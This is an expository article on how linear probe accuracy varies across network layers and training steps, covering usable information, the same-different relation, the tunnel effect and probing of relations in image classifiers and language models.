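# Probe accuracy across layers during training, and how network depth affects when abstract relations are learned

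## What does a probe attached to a layer measure?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of an input from the activity of a single layer of a neural network. For example, it might predict the tense of a sentence or whether a photograph shows a lion. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. If the probe then predicts the property well for new inputs, the property is easy to read from that layer. Fitting probes to every layer at many points in the network's training shows where and when the property becomes easy to read. These measurements can help show whether networks with many layers learn abstract relations, such as same or different, earlier or later than networks with few.

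Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes as heavily inspired by that work. In language processing, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates perhaps the first studies of this kind to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, then attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and called them probes.

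### Layers, training steps and network depth

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus an offset. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they form the input to the next layer. Activations depend on the network's input as well as on the weights, which change only during training.

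Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, an algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error would respond to a small change in each weight), and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps. At intervals, researchers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which lets them later rebuild the network as it was at that step.

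Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input x to what the layer computes, r(x), so that its output is x + r(x). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist of such layers, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector of activations per token at every layer. In models that generate text from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Researchers who probe a language model must therefore choose which vector to use, often the last token's or an average over all of them.

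Network depth is the number of layers a network has, and layer position is where one layer sits between input and output. The literature uses "deep" for both, but the distinction matters when comparing networks of different sizes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which probes worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model, a little over halfway through. In a 56-layer model, layer 15 would be only about a quarter of the way through. A comparison across networks therefore has to state whether it gives layer position as an index or as a fraction of network depth.

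### The probe and its profile

Suppose a layer produces the activation vector h for some input, and the property to predict has D possible values. A linear probe computes

softmax(W h + b)

where the matrix W has one row of weights for each value and b has one offset for each value. W h + b gives D scores, and the softmax function converts them into D probabilities that sum to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b so as to minimize the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct value). With two values, the probe draws one flat boundary through the space of activations and predicts according to the side on which h falls. Classes that such a boundary can divide without error are linearly separable.

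The activations h stay frozen while the probe trains. Alain and Bengio block the gradient where the probe meets the network, so the probe's errors don't affect the network's weights. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many locations at once. If the network has finished training, it takes less compute to run all the examples through it once, store the activations on disk and fit the probes to the stored copies. A linear probe also has a convex fitting problem, so the fit can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Probes with several layers lack that guarantee and may also learn the task themselves, in which case a high score reflects the probe's own learning (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022).

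*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of language-model training, averages the activations over all tokens of a text, trains a two-class linear probe at each layer for 50 passes through the data, and scores it on separate test examples. The separate test set is essential because a probe with very many inputs can fit even random labels. Some layers of image networks have millions of activations, so Alain and Bengio reduce the number before fitting a probe, for instance by keeping a fixed random sample of 1,000.

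The profile across layers is the set of all the probes' accuracies at one moment of training, ordered from input to output. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a simple case where researchers trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. Classifiers on the middle layers were the most accurate, and accuracy fell toward the output. With some preprocessing, a classifier at layer 12 reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous test statements.

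Belinkov writes the network as a function f, its activations at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a second function g that maps f_l(x) to the property. A score such as 94% depends on f and the data that trained it, and also on g and the data that trained and tested g, so it doesn't measure the layer alone. Lee and colleagues define a property as linearly represented at a layer, for a given model and distribution of inputs, if some W and b exist for which the expected error of W h + b stays below a stated tolerance, where h is the layer's activations. If the model, layer, property or distribution of inputs changes, the claim has to be tested again. A related technique, the logit lens, avoids fitting a probe by applying the network's own output layer to the activations of a middle layer, but it can show only which next-token predictions those activations already resemble.

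### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems at first to rule out any profile that rises. Let y be the property, x the input, and h1 and h2 the activations of two successive layers. The network computes h1 from x alone and h2 from h1 alone, so the four form a chain, y → x → h1 → h2, and the inequality states that

I(y; h2) ≤ I(y; h1) ≤ I(y; x).

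Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another. If the property is whether an image contains a lion, a layer can carry at most one bit of information about it, and never more than the raw pixels do. Yet probes at later layers are often more accurate than probes at earlier ones. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved at almost every layer from input to output in trained image networks.

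The two facts are compatible because mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and a linear probe has very little. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text contains all the information in the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a realistic reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the text.

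Xu and colleagues turn this into a definition. Fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log(probability given to the true Y) that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest average without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information, and the data processing inequality holds. If V contains only linear probes, H_V(Y|X) is the cross-entropy of the best possible probe, and the inequality no longer applies, so computation can create usable information. Probe accuracy is a coarser measure of the same quantity. It measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property, not whether the property is present.

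In standard language models, there is little doubt that a layer's activations contain the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers that process text from left to right map different prompts to different activations with probability one. Activations vary smoothly enough with the weights that the weight settings at which two given prompts produce the same activations form a set of measure zero. Random initial weights avoid this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. The input is therefore recoverable in principle at every layer and every training step, including step zero. Tests on 100,000 prompts found no identical activations in about 5 billion comparisons, and an algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error from the activations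 of a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

When a probe fails on such a model, any property that the text determines is still present in the layer, but the probe could not extract it. The theorem does not guarantee that extraction is easy. At the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart, which is enough for a proof but of little help to a linear classifier. The theorem also does not cover image networks, where pooling layers can permanently discard detail.

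*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that high accuracy may reflect the capacity of the probe, the architecture, or information already plain in the input. Researchers check for the effect of probe capacity with control tasks that have arbitrary labels. Lee and colleagues also separate the claim that a property is linearly decodable from the claim that the network uses it to produce its output, and a probe can support only the first claim.

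### The smallest abstract relation

An abstract relation does not depend on which particular items it relates. "Same" can apply to two triangles, two words or two musical notes, and someone who has grasped it can apply it to items they have never seen before. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) test for this ability in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* by training networks on pairs from one set of items and testing them on pairs from another set, with no items in common.

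The smallest instance of the relation has two bits, a and b. The table lists all four cases, with the activations of two hidden units (units between input and output) that compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a).

| a | b | Relation | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | same | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | different | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | different | 1 | 0 |

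No linear classifier can get all four cases right from a and b. Its score, w1·a + w2·b + c, would have to be positive for "same" and negative for "different". The two "same" cases require c > 0 and w1 + w2 + c > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2c > 0. The two "different" cases require w1 + c < 0 and w2 + c < 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2c < 0, contradicting the first sum. A linear classifier can get at most 3 of the 4 cases right, for example by answering "same" only when a + b is below 0.5, which gives the wrong answer for (1, 1).

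The hidden units' outputs sum to 0 for both "same" cases and 1 for both "different" cases, so a boundary at 0.5 classifies all four cases correctly.

When all four cases are equally frequent, the input and the hidden units each determine the relation completely, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it. The hidden layer keeps only 1.5 of the input's 2 bits because it sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point. But the usable information for a linear probe rises from 0 bits at the input to 1 bit at the hidden layer. It is 0 at the input because the cross-entropy there is lowest when every weight is zero and the probe gives each answer a probability of one half. A probe fitted in the usual way would therefore do no better than chance at the input, even though some linear classifier gets 3 of the 4 cases right.

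The same construction works for items of any size. In the version Geiger and colleagues give for vectors, the hidden units compute the differences in both directions for each component, and their sum is the total absolute difference between the two items. The weights don't depend on any particular item, so the rule also works for new ones. However, with real-valued vectors, any threshold above zero also accepts pairs that differ by a tiny amount. Geiger and colleagues prove that a network of this form can get arbitrarily close to a perfect solution but can't reach it.

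Training does find solutions that generalize. Networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on pairs of random 10-number vectors, rose above chance on unseen vectors almost immediately and needed more than 1,000 examples to approach perfect accuracy. Generalization depends heavily on how the items are coded. If every item has its own input unit, the units for test items are zero throughout training, so their weights never move from their random starting values and the network's answers on those items are unpredictable. The task is harder with images. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) recounts how early convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, struggled with it. However, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports that certain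 pretrained transformers reach near-perfect accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

The two-bit problem also appears in real probing results. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone is black exactly when "this stone belongs to the player to move" and "black is to move" are both true or both false. Colour therefore depends on whether two bits are the same, which can be hard for a linear probe to detect even when each bit is easy to detect.

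Complex relations build on simpler ones. "Grandmother of" combines "mother of" with "parent of". Judging the analogy "a is to b as c is to d" involves comparing a with b and c with d, then comparing the two results. If each comparison takes a layer, as it did with the two bits, extra layers might help, but making a solution possible is different from making it faster to learn.

### The grid of layers and training steps

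Probe accuracies can be arranged in a grid with layer position on one axis and training step on the other. Each cell holds the accuracy of a probe fitted at that layer of that checkpoint. The cells for one training step form a profile across layers, and the cells for one layer form a learning curve. A layer's onset step is the first checkpoint at which its probe accuracy passes a stated threshold. Every cell needs a new probe because the direction in which a layer encodes a property can change as the network trains.

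Probe accuracy at step zero, before any training, serves as a baseline. It is often well above chance because even random layers can make classes easier to separate. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) followed a 24-layer language model through 61 checkpoints, giving 1,464 cells for each property, one per layer and checkpoint. It tested linear probes on 164 two-way distinctions in the residual stream of one layer, and median accuracy rose from 0.653 in the untrained network to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. Nearly all the measurable improvement had occurred by then, and later accuracies were too close to the ceiling to rank layers or training steps. A useful grid needs closely spaced early checkpoints and a property hard enough to leave room for improvement.

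The measured onset of a representation also depends on the accuracy threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* marks the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.6, while *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add numbers, counts a representation as formed only when accuracy is at or near 100%. On the same grid, the two thresholds could place the onset many cells apart.

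We can ask three questions about the grid. The first is how the accuracy profile changes during training, and in particular whether the layers near the input improve first or all layers improve together. The second is whether the layer with the highest accuracy computes the property or is merely where the probe can read it most easily. The third is what changes when a network has more layers. Answering it requires comparing whole grids with different numbers of layers, and "earlier" can then mean either after fewer training steps or at a layer nearer the input. Only the number of steps concerns the speed of learning, and comparing networks by steps somewhat favours the deeper one, because each of its steps takes more computation.

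## How does the profile across layers change as a network trains?

In image classifiers, probes at every layer start out inaccurate if the task is hard, and training raises accuracy most at the layers near the output. Researchers worked this out mainly between 2016 and 2024, on networks far smaller than current ones, and have since followed the profile through training in speech and language models. Image classifiers have an obvious property to probe for, the class of the image, and they take little enough compute to train hundreds of times.

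### From random weights to a rising profile

Alain and Bengio began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. They fitted a probe before and after each operation and reported its error, the share of images it misclassified.

With random weights, before any training, test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The largest drop came at the first use of max(0, x). As in the two-bit example, this nonlinear step helps a linear probe, because some of the many random units happen to respond to combinations of pixels that distinguish digits. After training, error fell at almost every layer, but it is hard to see what training contributed because the untrained network had already reached 2%.

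Probe error can fall much further on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because random guesses are wrong 99.9% of the time. Alain and Bengio probed a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with most of its layers grouped into 16 residual blocks. Probe error was 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, by 0.01 at the eighth block.

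The probes were larger at later blocks, however. Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's output over the whole image, which left 256 numbers per image at the first block and 2,048 at the last. Larger probes may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between the eighth and thirteenth blocks, and every block in that range has 1,024 filters. The network is trained only to reduce the error at its output, so the steady improvement through the middle layers is a by-product.

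Alain and Bengio probed another ImageNet network, Inception v3, at four points during two weeks of training. At the first point, every probe was wrong on nearly all images. Error then fell, and after about 308,000 steps it was steadily lower in layers closer to the output. Four points are too few to show when each layer's probe began to improve. At 13 of the 17 probed locations, each probe used a random sample of 1,000 activations out of more than 100,000, so the probes probably understate how separable the classes were.

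A profile can also show that training has left layers unused. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, too many to train on MNIST in the ordinary way, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained successfully, but after 2,000 steps the probes found no useful signal in the first 64 layers, a problem that the network's overall error did not show.

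### Which layers settle first

Several studies found that layers near the input reach their final form before layers near the output, though they measured "final form" differently. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer's activations during training with the same layer's activations at the end. Their method runs the same images through both versions of the network and records every unit's outputs. For each version, it keeps the combinations of units that account for 99% of the variation. It then pairs combinations from the two versions so that each pair correlates as strongly as possible, and averages the m correlations:

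similarity = (ρ1 + ρ2 + … + ρm) / m.

A value near 1 means the layer has almost reached its final form, apart from a linear transformation. Raghu and colleagues applied this measure to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Similarity rose first in layers near the input and later in those toward the output, except at the very last layers.

Based on this finding, they then stopped updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. The third of ten layers, for instance, would stop changing after 30% of training. This saved computation, and the networks seemed to generalize slightly better. Early layers can therefore stop changing early without harm, although this doesn't prove that they would have stopped by themselves.

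Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, defined convergence as how fast a layer trains toward a minimum of the loss (the error that training reduces). They too found that layers near the input converge faster. They attribute this to flatter minima in these layers, where the gradient is more stable and each update is a better guide to the next. They also found that early layers tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the function the network computes, and later layers the rapidly varying parts.

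*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two other explanations from the literature. The gradients of early layers may vanish as the loss falls, or early layers may stay closer to their starting weights. If they stay close, measuring similarity to the final state can be misleading, because a layer that hardly changes is similar to its final state from the start, however slowly it learns.

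Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training images) and compared each layer with itself at every pair of epochs. The first layer's activations stayed very similar to their random starting state throughout training. Once the network fitted all its training images, they drifted back toward that state, although this happened only in sufficiently wide networks and depended on the optimizer. At least in this network, the first layer converged early mostly because it had to change so little.

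In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues divided the change in loss during training among the individual weights. They found that layers learned together, with learning often peaking at the same training steps. Layers can still finish at different times, and the order in which they finish also depends on training settings. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* reports that language models trained up to 1.5 times faster when each layer had its own learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

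None of these measures is probe accuracy, and a layer can settle before its probe accuracy does. Even after a layer's weights converge, its activations can change because they also depend on earlier layers, which may still be changing. Theorists have also described backward feature correction, in which learning in later layers improves the features of earlier ones. If a layer's activations converged exactly, its probe accuracy would stop changing too, but a similarity of 0.99 doesn't guarantee this. If 99 out of 100 directions match their final form perfectly, the average similarity is at least 0.99, but the remaining direction may be the one that separates two classes. Sharon and Dar saw a related result at the first layer, where similarity scores stayed high while probes fitted at different epochs disagreed more noticeably.

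A layer can also keep changing after its probe accuracy has levelled off. If training multiplies the layer's activations h by an invertible matrix A, a new probe with weights WA⁻¹ in place of W gives the same predictions, since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The layer may also be learning features unrelated to the probed property, or the probe may already classify almost every image correctly.

The order in which layers converge is a poor predictor of when a probe can read a property from them. In the trained ResNet-50, a probe on the first block still misclassifies 94% of images. If we set the onset threshold at 50% accuracy, only the last three blocks ever reach it, so the first block has no onset step even though it may be among the earliest to converge.

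Probe accuracy can also fall during part of training. When Sharon and Dar gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, the network's test error fell, rose as the network fitted those labels, and then fell again. Only the probe on the last of the four residual blocks clearly showed the same pattern in its error. Reporting only the onset step for that block would miss the later drop in accuracy.

### Where accuracy stops rising

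In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probe accuracy rose with depth up to the last block. When a network is large for its task, accuracy can level off at a much earlier layer. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, called the layers that add almost nothing "unproductive" and observed that they nearly pass their input along unchanged. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, studied what these layers do to the activations.

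Masarczyk and colleagues divide the network into an extractor, made up of the earlier layers, and a tunnel, made up of the rest. In the extractor, each layer makes the classes easier to separate, and probe accuracy climbs until it nearly matches the accuracy of the whole network. In the tunnel, probe accuracy barely changes, but the activations become more compressed. Images of the same class move closer together, and the centres of different classes move apart. They also counted the directions along which the activations vary appreciably, using a cutoff of a thousandth of the largest singular value (a measure of spread). This count, the numerical rank, fell to roughly the number of classes in the fully connected and plain convolutional networks.

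The table shows the first layer whose probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy, and that layer's position as a fraction of network depth. VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are both convolutional networks, but only ResNet-34 has residual connections. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. CINIC-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but more images.

| Network | Layers | Images | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
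|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 (31%) | layer 5 (38%) |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 (37%) | layer 7 (37%) |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 (42%) | layer 8 (42%) |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 (37%) | layer 7 (37%) |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 (59%) | layer 29 (85%) |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 (85%) | layer 30 (88%) |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 (50%) | layer 17 (50%) |

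In VGG-19 the two thresholds give the same layer, so the boundary is sharp. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 they give layers that are nine apart, so the tunnel's length depends heavily on the threshold.

The split appears early in training. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank of the later layers collapsed within the first 75 steps and stayed low. Checkpoints saved every ten epochs showed that the weights in the tunnel soon changed much less than those in the extractor. This can be consistent with the finding that layers near the input settle first, because a late layer's activations can keep changing while its weights stay almost constant, as long as the extractor that feeds it is still learning. These early measurements cover rank and weights, so they don't show when probe accuracy rises.

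Small changes in the tunnel's weights still matter. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset those layers to their starting weights, the network's performance dropped sharply. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* had found layers that researchers could reset without harm, many of which barely changed in training. The results may differ because that work reset layers one at a time, while resetting the whole tunnel removes many small adjustments at once.

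In networks without residual connections, adding layers mainly lengthened the tunnel. Fully connected networks of different depths all entered the tunnel at layer 4. VGG-16 and VGG-19 both reached 95% of their final accuracy on CIFAR-10 at layer 7, which is 44% of the way through VGG-16 and 37% of the way through VGG-19. The deeper network therefore reached this point earlier only as a fraction of its depth. Residual networks did not follow this pattern, since ResNet-18 needed 13 layers and ResNet-34 needed 20.

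Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, which performed about as well as the original until they had fewer layers than its extractor. Networks trained on fewer classes usually had longer tunnels. Classifying objects therefore seems to require a minimum number of layers, beyond which more layers do little for accuracy, though the minimum might be different for an abstract relation.

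In convolutional networks, the architecture partly explains the profile. Each unit responds only to a patch of the image, its receptive field, and the patch grows from layer to layer. Richter and colleagues found that probe accuracy in VGG networks levelled off at about the layer where the patch covered the whole image. Enlarging the images moved this point, even though it added no detail. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy rose mainly over the first two-thirds of the layers. With the same images enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, it rose little until the second half.

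Richter and colleagues then placed the small images on a large black background. The profile looked like the one for small images, so the size of the object mattered more than the size of the picture. Receptive fields can't be the whole explanation, because fully connected networks also have tunnels, and each of their units receives the entire image even in the first layer.

The profile also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. In most experiments, these probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel and less accurate in later layers. The compression in those later layers preserved the training classes but made the unseen classes harder for probes to distinguish.

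### Separation after accuracy has levelled off

Accuracy counts only whether each image falls on the correct side of a boundary, so it can't register classes that are already separate and move further apart. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a measure that can. For each layer they compared the spread of activations within classes to the spread between the classes' average activations:

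D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

The matrix S_w describes the variation within classes and S_b the variation between class averages. The symbol ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, a generalized form of matrix inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. D is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. He and Su found that, in trained networks, D at layer l is approximately

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

where D_0 is the starting value and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Every layer thus reduces D by about the same factor. If D falls a thousandfold in total, each layer of a 4-layer network reduces it about 5.6 times, and each layer of a 20-layer network about 1.4 times.

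The pattern emerges during training. He and Su observed it in fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers under three optimizers, and in other image classifiers. They describe the law as approximate and based on measurements, not on a proof.

The law describes how well each layer separates the classes, as measured by D, while the tunnel effect concerns accuracy. Every layer can therefore contribute equally to separation even though the tunnel's layers add almost nothing to accuracy. In a tunnel, classes that a flat boundary can already divide become tighter and further apart, which lowers D without changing accuracy. So layers can still be separating the classes further where the probe profile is flat.

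### Easy examples and broad classes come first

A profile averages over many images, and some images need fewer layers than others. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur measured this with a different kind of probe. For each image, the probe finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations at a given layer and predicts their most common class. An image's prediction depth is the first layer where the probe agrees with the network's final answer and keeps agreeing at every later layer.

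For the same images, Baldock and colleagues recorded the training step after which the network's answer stopped changing. VGG-16 tended to learn images with low prediction depth early. The correlation ranged from 0.70 on CIFAR-10 to 0.83 on CIFAR-100.

They found a similar parallel between training time and layer depth when they gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Early in training, the network tended to assign the mislabelled images to their original classes, and it learned the false labels only later. In the finished network, probes at the earlier layers predicted the original classes, while probes near the output predicted the false labels.

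The correlation could arise even if the early layers didn't learn first, because an image that looks typical of its class may be easy both to learn and to classify after a few layers. The way a network trains also affects the layer at which its answers settle. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss function and optimizer that did not encourage confident predictions, the probes classified the training images accurately only at the last layers.

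Networks also learn broad categories before narrower ones. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into three broad groups (398 classes of animals, 522 of artifacts and 80 others). They trained networks on the original classes and checked whether each answer fell into the right group. Guessing the right group is easier than guessing the right class, so they compared the result with random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs for the meaningful groups and after 64 for the random ones. The relative advantage shrank as the groups became narrower. With 18 groups of animals, ResNet-50 took 48 epochs for the meaningful groups and 114 for the random ones.

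Malashin and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. With 72 groups, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both took 31 epochs to reach 95% of their best accuracy on the meaningful groups. On random groups, where accuracy follows the accuracy on individual classes, ResNet-18 took 88 epochs and ResNet-50 took 114. This difference does not show that ResNet-50 learned fine distinctions more slowly, because each network's threshold was relative to its own best accuracy and ResNet-50 had a higher target. It ended at 79% on the individual classes, against 69.8% for ResNet-18.

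Malashin and colleagues used probes at several checkpoints to test whether a network learns broad classes in its early layers. Later layers gave higher accuracy for both broad and narrow classes, and no middle layer matched the top layers even on the three broad groups. The results don't support the hypothesis, which one might expect to hold if early layers settle first and the network learns broad classes first. At least for these classes, how early in training a network learns a distinction doesn't determine how close to the input a probe can read it.

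The same study found that probes at the first layers of a vision transformer were more accurate early in training than at the end, for both broad and narrow classes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and adds a classification token from which it reads the final answer. Malashin and colleagues attribute the decline to the gradual removal of excess information from the classification token. They probed only that token, which had given better results than an average over all tokens, so the early layers may still have held the class information in the patch tokens.

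## What does the layer with the highest accuracy say about where information is represented?

The layer with the highest probe accuracy is where a given kind of probe can most easily predict a given label. The network may have computed the property several layers earlier, and it may use the property at other layers or not at all. The best layer can also change with the label, the probe, the test examples and how researchers summarize accuracy across layers.

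### The shape depends on the label

In trained networks, probe accuracy commonly changes across layers in one of a few ways. It can rise steadily to the last layer, as it does for image classes in ResNet-50, or peak in the middle, as it does for true and false statements in Llama-3-8B. It can also reach its maximum near the input and then stay flat or decline. The pattern can differ between labels in the same network.

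Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for two properties. Accuracy at detecting snakes rose with depth all the way to the output. The other property was a boundary between a finely patterned region and a smooth one, such as a baseball's stitching next to its plain cover. Accuracy at detecting these boundaries was highest in the middle layers.

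ImageNet has 17 classes of snake, so training pushes the network to separate snakes from everything else at its output. Texture boundaries are useful mainly for building other features, and Konz and colleagues suggest that later layers combine them into features of whole objects. But the test set for texture boundaries had only 20 images, so one image could change a probe's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

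*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu et al., 2024) probed nine language models with 18 to 40 layers on nine two-way classification tasks. For statements about cities, accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and then stayed nearly perfect. For questions requiring several steps of reasoning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The paper concluded that models process simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in later layers.

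This conclusion is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues also counted a task as easy if probes did well on it in early or middle layers. They measured difficulty separately by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct the questions directly, but its accuracy doesn't always match the probe results. On a set of common claims, the model scored 56%, barely better than guessing, yet probe accuracy levelled off in early layers and Jin and colleagues classed the task as easy.

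### Relations in finished language models

More recent studies have probed language models for relations. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied the relation between a sentence and its language, tense, subjectivity (whether it expresses an opinion or a fact) or truth. They first prompted the model to classify a sentence, for example as past, present or future, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the model's activations for the sentence without the prompt.

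In Llama-3.1-8B, probes matched the model's answers about language and tense well even in early layers. For subjectivity and truth, the match improved and peaked in the middle layers. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern except for subjectivity, where its answers hardly varied between sentences and so were trivial to predict at any layer.

These probes predict what the model would answer, whether or not the answer is correct. On subjectivity, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the most common label. The middle peak therefore shows where a probe best predicts the model's own judgements.

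Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested relations between pairs of words from WordNet, a database of English words. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". The probe chose among five classes for the second word: a synonym of the first, an antonym (its opposite), a hypernym (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog"), a hyponym (a more specific one, as "beagle" is for "dog"), or unrelated.

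In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 0.98 for antonyms, 0.84 for hyponyms, 0.75 for hypernyms and 0.74 for synonyms. In this model and the two smaller ones tested, accuracy at the best layer was at most 0.09 above the average over all layers. The position of the best layer varied by relation and model, with wide margins of error. Diera and Scherp conclude that no particular layer specializes in these relations.

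Probe scores rose more clearly for factual relations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, probed five language models for 42 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a building's architect. Each probe received the activations at the last token of the name and had to pick the first token of the answer from the model's whole vocabulary. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the correct token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on.

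For facts about people, the average score rose from 0.44 at layer 0, the input embeddings, to 0.69 at the best layer, which was roughly 50–80% of the way through the network. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a language model to compile the facts, so they repeated the test on human-curated facts. In all three models they retested, accuracy peaked about 75% of the way through and dipped slightly at the final layer.

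These results don't establish that tense comes first, then truth, then facts about people, because the studies probed different tokens. Valer and colleagues probed the last token of a sentence, Diera and Scherp averaged over all tokens, and Ravfogel and colleagues used the last token of a name. A name often has several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can retrieve a fact about the person. Accuracy could therefore peak in a later layer even if the relation is simple.

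### Summarizing a profile in one number

Researchers often reduce a profile to a single number so they can compare labels or networks. They may report the peak layer or the first layer above a threshold. Diera and Scherp also report the centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy:

centre = Σ l·a_l / Σ a_l,

where a_l is the accuracy at layer l. To compare networks of different depths, they divide the result by the index of the last layer, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

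Suppose two networks have five layers each, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. From layer 0 to layer 4, the probe accuracies are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 in profile A, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in profile B.

| Summary | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 2, 3 and 4 tie | 2 |
| First layer at 0.6 or above | 1 | 2 |
| First layer at 0.7 or above | 2 | 2 |
| Layer with the largest gain over the one before | 2 | 2 |
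| Centre of mass | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| Centre of mass after subtracting chance | 2.85 | 2.20 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the two profiles look identical, although accuracy stays high in one and collapses in the other. With a threshold of 0.6, A seems earlier, but its centre of mass is later. The two measures can give different orderings because a threshold marks where accuracy first reaches a set level, while the centre of mass also depends on how long accuracy stays high.

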